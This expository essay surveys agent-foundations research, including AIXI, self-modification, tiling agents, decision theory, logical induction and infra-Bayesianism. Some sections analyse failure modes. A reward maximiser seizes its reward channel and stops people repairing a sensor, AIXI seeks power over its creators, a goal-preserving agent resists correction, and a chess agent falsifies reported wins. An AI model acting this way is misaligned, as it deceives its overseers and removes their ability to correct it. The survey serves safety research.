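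The weight 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance of writing p by flipping a coin for each bit, so every extra bit halves a program's weight. The sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to the end of a shorter one. After x, the next bit is 1 with probability M(x1) / M(x).

Suppose the sequence so far is 0101 and only two programs fit it. One is five bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is nine bits long and prints 0101 followed by nothing but 1s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/512, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the next bit is 0 with probability 16/17, or about 0.94. If the next bit is 1 instead, the shorter program no longer fits and is ruled out.

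If a computable process produces the bits, some program for it has positive weight from the start. Each bad prediction by the mixture shifts weight from rival programs towards that one, so the mixture can't keep making large errors. This result too assumes that the true process is among the candidates, though here the candidates include every computable process.

Some programs print 0101 and then run forever without printing anything else. They contribute to M(0101) but not to the probability that the next bit is 0 or the probability that it is 1, so those two probabilities can add up to less than 1. No algorithm can identify and remove all such programs.

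### The AIXI formula

At each step t, AIXI takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. Its hypotheses are programs that read the actions and print the percepts:

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p for which U(p, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ

If m is the last step that counts, AIXI's action at step t is

aₜ = argmax_{aₜ} Σ_{eₜ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

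The formula is easiest to read from the right. ξ is the total weight of the programs that would produce a given series of percepts in response to a given series of actions. Programs inconsistent with what AIXI has already seen contribute nothing, which is how AIXI learns. The bracket adds up the rewards still to come. Each Σ averages over the percepts that might arrive at one step, and each max takes the value of the best action AIXI could choose next. The argmax at the front picks the first action of the best plan. Shannon's ideal chess program also works backwards through a tree, but it uses the worst case for the opponent's moves, whereas AIXI averages over possible worlds.

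AIXI can't be computed because that would require determining which of infinitely many programs match its history, including programs that may never print another percept. A real computer could run ever more programs for ever longer, and its estimate of each weight would rise towards the true value, but it couldn't compute how close the estimate was. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) therefore describes AIXI as a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm, and as "only limit-computable", meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the answer but can't detect when they have settled. Later work established this for versions of AIXI whose plans may be slightly worse than the best one. Finding the exact best action may be harder, because two plans can be so close in value that no amount of computing shows which is better.

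Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent can get more reward than AIXI in one environment without getting less in another. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that this guarantees little about how well AIXI does in any particular environment. Nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, which would begin with no knowledge of roads, even though Google's car system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

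The choice of U causes a more serious difficulty, since a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives two priors, each universal in the required sense, that make AIXI misbehave drastically. For example, if the shortest programs describe worlds that permanently punish any departure from a fixed routine, AIXI may never depart from it, and so never find out that the punishment isn't real. The paper also shows that when intelligence is measured using a different universal prior from AIXI's own, AIXI can score close to the minimum and any computable policy can score close to the maximum.

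### Why a reward maximiser would seize its reward channel

AIXI does not form values. Its formula fixes its goal, which is to maximise the sum of the rewards it receives from outside, and it learns from experience only which actions bring more reward. A delivery robot run by AIXI would go around lawns only as long as it expected this to affect its reward.

This also gives it a motive to take over its reward channel, the equipment and people through which reward reaches it. The robot's reward comes from a sensor on the customer's door, so the hypothesis that reward depends on parcels and the hypothesis that it depends on the sensor fit everything the robot has seen equally well. The robot can find out which is right by tripping the sensor once without a parcel.

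Suppose the robot has 100 days left, earns 8.76 a day by honest delivery and would earn 10 a day if tripping the sensor worked. If it considers the two hypotheses equally likely, the test has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × (0 + 99 × 8.76), or about 934. Delivering every day is worth 876. The test is the better choice whenever the sensor hypothesis has a probability above about 7%. If the test succeeds, the robot has a reason to stop anyone who might repair the sensor, because a repair would reduce what it earns.

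*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) cites a 2022 argument by Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose to give it. The argument is strongest for an agent that can test the sensor safely. If the designers would switch the robot off after one suspicious reading, the test is worth much less, at least until the robot can stop them.

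### Utility functions other than reward

Wyeth and Hutter replace the reward in AIXI's formula with a utility function over whole histories of actions and percepts. Designers can then give AIXI almost any goal they can define on such histories. The function has to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future must matter less and less. Otherwise, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, and 0 if it never presses. It should press at some point, but pressing one step later would always be better.

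With this change, researchers must decide how to treat programs that stop printing. They have usually treated the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. They must then assign a utility to lives that end early, and their choice affects how the agent behaves. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter studied agents whose rewards are all negative and found suicidal behaviour, as one would expect if death counts as zero, which is higher than any negative total. Wyeth and Hutter see no strong argument that the missing probability matches any real chance of death. They propose treating it as ignorance about what happens next, and judging each plan by the worst possibility consistent with that ignorance.

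In their example, the agent's choice depends on whether the end of the interaction means death or ignorance. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time it has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ. If the end means death, always choosing action 1 has value 1 and always choosing action 2 has value 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. If the end means ignorance, and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst possible future is a reward of 1 at every step. Always choosing action 2 then has value 4/3, so the agent prefers it. The two readings agree when rewards are never negative and can be zero, because the worst possible future then gives zero reward, as death does.

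The new reading also makes the value of a plan somewhat easier to approximate, but Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. Letting a designer choose any utility function doesn't stop the agent from tampering with its inputs either. If the function counts camera images of delivered parcels, the robot can hold a photograph in front of the camera. A designer still has to supply the function, so this version of AIXI doesn't form its own values either.

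### AIXI inside its own world

AIXI can't represent the possibility that something in the world will change AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think that the game is running their mind. AIXI's hypotheses are computable environments, and since AIXI is not computable, no environment that contains AIXI is among them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) raises the same problem for worlds with several agents. If one AIXI's environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is not among the first one's hypotheses.

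The most direct fix is to have a single universal distribution predict the agent's actions and percepts together, as one sequence. Researchers had generally assumed that this agent, which Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI, would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can fail in one of the simplest possible environments, where each percept just repeats the last action. For some infinite sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match. The failure comes from the programs that stop printing. Rescaling the predictions at each step so that they add up to 1 lets the agent learn any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions it takes.

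The failure requires a worst-case series of actions that no program could generate, which makes it less serious. Joint AIXI might never choose such a series, and Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would behave well in practice.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of a version of AIXI that Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor published in 2015. Its hypotheses are machines that can consult a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about what such machines will do and answers at random where a definite yes or no would lead to a contradiction. An agent with access to the oracle can be one of the machines it reasons about, so it can have true beliefs about a world that contains it. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

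### Three ways to judge a change of goals

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system would want to keep its goals, because they are more likely to be achieved if its future self still pursues them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument in the AIXI framework and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in one particular way.

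In this model, each action specifies both what the agent does in the world and which utility function it will have from the next step on. The agent can always keep its current function. Its designers must decide which utility function it uses to judge the future, and whether it takes into account that it will act differently once its utility function changes.

Suppose an agent values paperclips at 1 each. It can make 100 paperclips, or it can take a pill that makes it value staples at 1 each and then make 1,000 staples. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three agents, which evaluate the pill differently:

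| Agent | How it judges the future | Value of refusing | Value of the pill | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 100 | 1,000 | Takes it |
| Ignorant | By its present function, as if the pill won't change what it does | 100 | 100 | Either |
| Realistic | By its present function, knowing the pill will change what it does | 100 | 0 | Refuses |

The ignorant agent expects to keep making paperclips after swallowing the pill. If it does swallow the pill, perhaps by accident, it will make staples instead.

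Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem for each agent. In the model, utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. An optimal choice for a hedonistic agent is to switch to a utility function that assigns 1 to everything, which guarantees it the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), whatever happens. An ignorant agent gives the same value to two plans that differ only in how they modify the agent, so it may rewrite itself into something useless at any time.

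The theorem about the realistic agent supports Omohundro's view. If the agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic standard, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good, judged by the *original* utility function. A new policy that would do worse after some possible percept would lower the value of the agent's current plan, so an optimal agent doesn't adopt it, and the same reasoning applies to each later version of the agent. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains from the change, a condition that Everitt and colleagues removed.

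The theorem assumes that the world doesn't respond to the modification itself. If a trader offers 150 paperclips to any agent that takes the pill, the realistic agent should accept, since 150 is more than 100. It keeps its goals only because that is usually the best way to get paperclips.

Everitt and colleagues also point out that the result protects the utility function but not the information that goes into it. In their example, an agent that plays chess for reward through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. A realistic agent leaves the function alone, because a version of itself that was satisfied with any move would win fewer games. But it might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. A realistic reward maximiser keeps its goal of getting reward and takes control of the reward channel to achieve it.

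Goal preservation helps designers only if the first utility function was right. If it was wrong, the realistic agent will resist correction. If the designers meant the utility function to change as the agent learned, the agent may also modify itself to stop learning. The theorem explains why an agent with settled values might try to prevent further value formation, if it foresees the change and can stop it, but it doesn't explain where the first utility function came from.

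### Why the result fails for bounded agents

The realistic agent never makes a mistake. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that the guarantee no longer holds for agents with bounded rationality.

The step-by-step proof suggests why. A perfect agent chooses a successor exactly as good as itself, so it passes on no error. Suppose instead that an agent can't detect changes that reduce what it values by 1% or less, and it adopts a successor whose goals are slightly off. By the first agent's standard, the future is now worth 99% of what it was. The successor judges the next change by its own goals and has the same blind spot. If each of 100 changes loses 1% of what is left, the last version achieves 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of what the first one wanted, even though no version accepted a change it could see was bad.

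When the paperclip agent makes an ordinary mistake, it produces fewer paperclips that day. A mistaken rewrite can affect every later decision, including decisions about further rewrites. These errors won't necessarily accumulate, since some would cancel out and a careful agent could check its goals against a copy of the originals. But someone would still have to show that these safeguards work, and the theorem for perfect agents doesn't help with that.

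### Löb's theorem and tiling agents

Limited agents also have trouble evaluating successors cleverer than themselves. Everitt and colleagues' agent evaluates a new policy by working out what it would do, but a limited agent can't do this for a cleverer successor. Similarly, a chess player who could work out what a stronger player would do would already play as well as that player. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked how an agent could trust a successor on general grounds, without predicting its actions. They called this the problem of *tiling agents*, because the properties that make the agent trustworthy should repeat from one version to the next like tiles on a floor.

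They studied agents that take an action only if they can prove, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe. Suppose such an agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory but has more time to look for proofs. The obvious argument for building it is that the successor will only do things that T proves safe, and whatever T proves is true, so everything the successor does will be safe.

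The agent has to make this argument inside T. Write □φ for "T proves φ". The agent then needs T to prove □φ → φ for every sentence φ of the form "action a is safe". Löb's theorem makes that impossible for any trustworthy theory that includes ordinary arithmetic:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

So if T proves "if T proves that driving off the bridge is safe, then driving off the bridge is safe", T also proves that driving off the bridge is safe. A theory that proved such a conditional for every action would also prove that every action is safe. Levine notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction: a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

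The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. If T proved ψ, it would also prove that it proves ψ, and from those two facts it would prove φ. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves □ψ → □φ. By assumption T proves □φ → φ, and together these give □ψ → φ. That is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and therefore φ.

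The agent could instead build a successor that uses a weaker theory, which T can prove sound. That successor would have to do the same, so each generation could prove less than the one before. *Working through a small tiling result* gives an example in which a bot counts as good if it takes a chocolate and admits only good successors, and Löb's theorem again leads to a contradiction. The paper attributes this to seeking one fixed-length proof that all future proofs, of any length, are trustworthy, and suggests proving something about each new successor as it comes along instead.

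### Trust between an agent and its successors

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggested another way around the obstacle, but he didn't prove that any probabilistic agent tiles. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches the first such results for updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before seeing its current observations. The paper says that one agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. This definition also covers people deciding whether to trust an AI system, and an AI system that is content to let people modify it.

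Their simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. The trader who pays for taking the pill violates this assumption too. Under it, every policy that involves self-modification has an equally good alternative with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has already chosen all its future actions has no later decisions to trust.

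A more realistic agent decides about each situation as it arises, which can leave it worse off than if it made its decisions together. Suppose someone asks it to press a green or red button twice, and wipes its memory of the first press in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press is more than two-thirds likely to be red, pressing red looks better, and it would gain by rewriting itself to choose both presses together. The second theorem assumes that such cases don't arise.

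In their third theorem, the agent knows the rule it will use for later decisions but not which actions the rule will select. It still has no strict reason to modify itself, which is the kind of trust Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted. The assumptions are strong, though. A modification can change the response to only one observation and can't set off further modifications. The agent must also expect its later choice to be as good as the best action it could name now, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They call the results mathematical sketches and hope to relax the assumptions with logical induction, a theory of how a limited reasoner can assign probabilities to mathematical claims and come to trust its later beliefs.

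Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, no longer treats self-modification as a special kind of action that is certain to work. According to his *understanding trust project update*, from January 2026, every action in the new model has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He considers the paper an incremental improvement. In his *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), Demski recalls that it grew out of Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that the instances of an updateless agent might communicate with each other.

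His research for 2026 moves from self-trust to trust between different reasoners. *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at the research training programme MATS, describes a model with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing the progress of AI. The question is when the first should trust the second. Both inductors revise their beliefs as they go, so neither can judge everything from its starting beliefs, as an updateless agent does.

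## Decision and belief for an agent inside its world

Demski's work on trust draws on updateless decision theory and logical induction, which researchers developed for problems that AIXI never faces. No computer in AIXI's world can run a copy of AIXI to predict it, and AIXI can always finish its calculations before acting. But anyone with a copy of the program of an AI system on ordinary hardware may be able to predict that system. The system also often has to act on guesses about mathematics, and it shares the world with people and programs too complicated for it to model exactly.

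### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case for predictable agents is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a clear one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to take that box alone. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents.

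Suppose the agent cares only about money, so dollars can stand in for utility. Agents who take one box get 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 on average. Agents who take both get 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000. One-boxers do better on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

Decision theorists nevertheless disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put the competing theories in a common form. All of them rate an action a by its expected utility,

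EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o

where P(a ↪ o) is the probability that o would come about if the agent did a. They differ over how to work out that probability.

Under *causal decision theory*, an agent evaluates an action by imagining a change to that action and whatever it causes, with everything else left as it is. Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. Since the choice can't affect p, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is. The predictor can follow this argument too, so a causal decision theorist usually finds the opaque box empty and leaves with $1,000.

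*Evidential decision theory* uses the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a), which measures how likely o is given that the agent did a. Taking one box is strong evidence that the opaque box contains the million, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box and usually gets the money. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) credits Allan Gibbard and William Harper with showing in 1978 that the two theories differ on this point.

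Evidential reasoning goes wrong when an action is only a symptom of what causes the outcome. In the imaginary world of the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth 1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smoked and nobody else did, an evidential decision theorist would value smoking at 11,000 and abstaining at 990,000, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem. She would abstain, giving up 1,000 without affecting the lesion. Some evidential decision theorists reply that an agent who has already noticed her craving learns nothing more from her choice, so she can smoke. But the same reply leads her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

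Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a single rule that would have an agent take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem. In *functional decision theory*, an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Two calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither causes the other's result. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*, because both displays depend on the same sum. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is in effect computing the agent's decision function, so the prediction depends on that function's output. When the agent considers taking both boxes, it therefore imagines that the opaque box is probably empty. The lesion does not compute the function, so considering smoking does not change the agent's probability of having the lesion.

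| Theory | What changes when the agent considers another action | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Everything correlated with the action | One box | Abstain |
| Causal | Whatever the action causes | Both boxes | Smoke |
| Functional | Whatever depends on the decision function's output | One box | Smoke |

### Choosing a policy before looking

The two older theories, causal and evidential decision theory, both do badly in some problems. Derek Parfit imagined a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy offers her a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. Once she is safe in the city, she has nothing to gain by paying, according to both theories. If she follows either theory and knows it, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave her behind. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000,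 hitchhikers who would pay lose $10,990 on average (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000), and those who wouldn't pay lose $990,000 (0.99 × $1,000,000).

The problem arises because the hitchhiker updates on having arrived. She stops considering the possibility that the driver leaves her in the desert, even though her decision about paying determines how likely that is. In 2009 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed an *updateless decision theory* for agents that don't update this way. The agent keeps the probabilities it started with and uses them to rank whole policies. It then responds to each observation as the best policy prescribes.

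Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging*, from the same year, shows how demanding this can be for an agent. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying can only cost you $100. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 in expectation and a policy of refusing was worth nothing, so an updateless agent pays.

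Yudkowsky and Soares name Dai among their precursors, and their theory includes much of his idea. Their agent uses an observation only to identify which output of its function it is choosing, so in the hitchhiker problem it pays the driver. Under the formula in their paper, the agent chooses one output at a time, though they say they would rather have it choose a whole policy. The difference matters in some problems with several agents. Dai described a simple one in 2010. Two copies of an agent, labelled 1 and 2, must each choose A or B, and each gets $10 only if their choices differ. If the agent considers only what to do on seeing the label 1, it has to guess what it would do on seeing the label 2, but if it chooses a policy, it can settle on "A if 1, B if 2" and always win.

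### Whether taking one box is rational

Causal decision theorists know that in Newcomb's problem they end up poorer than people who take only the opaque box. The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1999 that this does not count against them, because the predictor rewards irrationality. A person who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than she would have got by taking only the opaque one, whatever it contains. She ends up poorer only because the opaque box she was offered was empty.

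Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a problem is unfair if it rewards agents for *how* they decide. A predictor could pay only agents who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take, so any agent can get rich by predictably taking one. They also point out that a causal decision theorist who heard about the game before the prediction would want to bind herself to taking one box. They doubt that a theory can be the right account of rational choice if, by its own standards, its followers should stop using it. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time in this way.

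The philosopher William MacAskill attacked functional decision theory in 2019 with a case in which following it looks disastrous. You must take one of two boxes. The right box costs $100 and the left is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in the left box if she expected you to take the right one. She errs once in 10²⁴ cases. You look into the left box and see the bomb. Even if burning to death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a policy of always taking the left box loses almost nothing on average, because the bomb is there only when the predictor has erred, while a policy of taking the right one loses $100. If you follow functional decision theory, you therefore take the left box and die. MacAskill considers this plainly irrational, because you can see that you are in the rare case where the policy fails.

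Both sides calculate correctly, but they disagree about whether a theory of rational choice should assess an act in the situation the agent is in or a policy across all the situations it might have been in. People who design agents have less need to settle this, because they choose a program before anyone predicts what it will do. A designer who expects her agent to face Newcomb's problem should build one that takes one box, even if Joyce is right about people who are already facing the boxes. She would still have to judge how often real predictors respond to an agent's program as the predictor in Newcomb's problem does.

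MacAskill also questioned subjunctive dependence. He doubted that physical facts alone determine which function a device is computing, since the same calculator can count as doing different sums if we read its symbols differently. Predictions also range from guesses based on the agent's nationality, which don't model the agent's decision function at all, to full simulations of that function. Functional decision theorists take both boxes when the predictor goes by nationality and one box when it runs a full simulation, so their choice must switch at some point between these cases. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the dependence to be weaker when the predictor's model is imperfect, but applying this answer to an intermediate case would require a way to measure how strong the dependence is.

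### What would follow from a different output

A functional decision theorist also has to work out what would happen if her decision function returned something other than its actual output. Mathematics determines the output of a fixed function on a fixed input, so supposing a different output is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 equals 7337. Philosophers call such a supposition a *counterpossible*, and they have no agreed account of what follows from one. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this their theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

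Demski and Garrabrant's survey of embedded agency describes an agent choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note. The agent looks for proofs of statements such as "if I take the ten, I get nothing", and takes the note with the higher proven payoff. If it finds a proof of that statement, it takes the five. The statement is then true, because ordinary logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. Löb's theorem shows that such a proof can exist, so the agent can take the worse note without making a logical error.

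Yudkowsky and Soares considered having the agent ask instead what would happen if it used a different decision function. This raises the same difficulty, because the agent would also have to imagine that everyone who predicts its real function predicts the output of the imaginary one. In practice, they give the agent a graph showing which things depend on its output. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the output to the agent's action and another runs to the prediction, which determines what is in the box. The agent can then apply the rules the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for causal graphs.

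This works only if the graph is right. Pearl explained how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical dependence. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls the lack of any method for detecting such dependence in raw data the theory's biggest open problem. In the textbook cases, the agent doesn't face this problem because whoever draws the graph has already identified the dependence.

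### A market in mathematical claims

The agent needs reasonable beliefs about mathematics it hasn't finished working out, including what programs will do. Standard probability theory can't supply them, because it requires the agent to assign probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what it knows. For example, the definition of π determines whether some distant digit is a 7, so the theory requires a probability of 0 or 1, but a sensible person who hasn't calculated the digit would say 10%.

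Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI developed a theory of such beliefs in *Logical Induction* (2016). *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) is a shorter account that explains the theory using a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence on day n is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves more theorems each day.

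The traders in this market are computer programs. A trader may use any method to decide what to buy and sell on day n, provided that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that is consistent with the proofs so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

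Suppose that on day n the market prices the sentence "digit number 2ⁿ of π is a 7". The example uses digit 2ⁿ because a trader would have time to compute digit n. If the price kept returning to 50 cents, a trader could sell a share each time and pay out on only about one in ten, for an average profit of 40 cents. If the price kept returning to 5 cents, a trader could buy shares and make an average of 5 cents on each. By waiting for old bets to settle before making new ones, a trader can limit its possible losses while its profits accumulate. Neither pattern can continue in an inductor, so the price must approach 10 cents. Once the deductive process has computed a digit, the price of the sentence about that digit moves to $1 or $0.

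The argument assumes that no fast rule picks out positions in the digits of π where 7s are unusually common. Most mathematicians believe this, but nobody has proved it. If such a rule existed, some trader would use it, and the inductor's prices would come to reflect it.

Garrabrant and colleagues obtained a long list of results by describing a trader that would profit if the result were false:

- **Convergence.** The price of each sentence settles down to a limit. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy one share low, sell it high and repeat, making 20 cents each time and never risking more than one share. In the limit, the prices also obey the laws of probability.
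- **Calibration.** Take a long list of sentences that the deductive process eventually settles, and look at those priced at about 80 cents. The proportion that turn out true keeps returning to about 80%. The theorem does not guarantee that it stays there, because the inductor may have to wait a long time to find out about its mistakes.
- **Self-trust.** If the inductor supposes that on some later day it will give a sentence a probability above 90%, its probability for the sentence now, on that supposition, is at least about 90%. So it can rely on conclusions that it hasn't reached yet and can't yet predict.

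The self-trust result avoids Löb's theorem because it concerns high probabilities rather than proofs. But an agent could trust its later self's mathematics completely and still object to that self's goals.

Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it adds another trader to a combined fund and limits how much each member can lose. It then searches through possible prices until it finds some at which the fund can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if the traders' orders change smoothly with prices. The brute-force search takes far too long for practical use, so the algorithm shows only that a computer could in principle be a logical inductor.

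Another limitation is that the criterion concerns the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove in *Logical Induction* that changing an inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it an inductor. An inductor could price every sentence about 7s at 90 cents for the first billion days and still satisfy the criterion. The theorems therefore guarantee little about how good an inductor's beliefs are on any particular day.

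Logical induction helps with part of the Newcomb problem. As Levine suggests, an agent that meets an unfamiliar program could use a logical inductor to estimate whether the program will cooperate before anyone has proved it either way. An agent could estimate a predictor's behaviour in the same way. Logical induction helps much less with counterpossibles. If the agent is nearly certain that it will take one box, its probability that the opaque box is full *given that it takes both* is a ratio of two tiny prices. If the agent never takes both, traders have almost no opportunity to profit by correcting that ratio.

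### Infra-Bayesianism

A logical inductor has more computing power than any of the traders it has to withstand, but real agents don't have more computing power than the world around them. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that an agent needs more computing power than any hypothesis it works with. Real agents, like AIXI, are therefore too big to be part of their own hypotheses. If the truth isn't among an agent's hypotheses, Bayes' rule can make the agent very confident of something false.

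*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who both know the rules of a game and are learning each other's strategies. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. But a strategy that learns to play well against everything in H may not belong to H. In that case, if both players learn well, each is using a strategy that the other has ruled out.

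Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism*, which they began publishing in 2020, for agents in this position. Its hypotheses describe only part of how the world works and leave the rest open. A self-driving car might have precise probabilities for how its brakes behave, for instance, and only rough limits on what other drivers will do. Formally, the agent replaces a single probability distribution with a closed, convex set of them, and values an option by its worst expected utility over the set Ψ:

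E_Ψ[U] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[U]

The agent picks the option whose lowest possible expected value is highest. Suppose all it knows about an event is that its probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A bet that pays 10 if the event happens could have an expected value anywhere from 3 to 7, so the agent values the bet at 3 and prefers a guaranteed 4. A Bayesian who treated every probability in that range as equally likely would value the bet at 5 and take it.

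No single probability could produce the infra-Bayesian's valuations. A bet that pays 10 if the event *doesn't* happen is also worth 3 to the agent, yet the two bets together pay 10 for certain, so under a single probability their values would add up to 10. If a fair coin decides which of the two bets the agent holds, its chance of winning is one half whatever the event's probability is, so the mixture is worth 5. This violates the independence axiom, which requires a mixture of two options worth 3 to be worth 3 as well. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that the worst-case rule follows from a set of axioms in which a weaker condition replaces independence.

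Agents that reason with sets of probabilities can easily go back on their own plans. Take an urn like one that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and you win 10 if it is yellow. If it isn't, you are told so and bet on red or black, winning 10 if you are right. Before the draw, planning to bet on black is better. That plan is worth 6.67, because you win if the ball is black or yellow, which has a probability of exactly two thirds. Planning to bet on red is worth only 3.33 in the worst case, when the urn has no yellow balls.

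Now suppose the ball isn't yellow, and you apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in your set. There might be no black balls at all, so a bet on black is worth 0 in the worst case, and a bet on red is worth at least 3.33. You would drop your plan and bet on red. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by storing a second number with each distribution, which records the value of the possibilities that it has since ruled out. In this case, that is what a yellow ball would have been worth:

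| Urn | Stored value from yellow | Total if you bet on red | Total if you bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 black, no yellow | 0 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| No black, 60 yellow | 6.67 | 10 | 6.67 |
| Worst case | | 3.33 | 6.67 |

The agent still bets on black, as it planned. Like Dai's updateless agent, it takes into account situations it knows it isn't in. LessWrong's *infra bayesianism* page describes the theory as leading naturally to an implementation of updateless decision theory.

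### Testing the idea in small problems

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind. They gave it a version of Newcomb's problem with 1 in the clear box and 10 in the opaque one. The agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was lower, which is the best policy in each case. However, the agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

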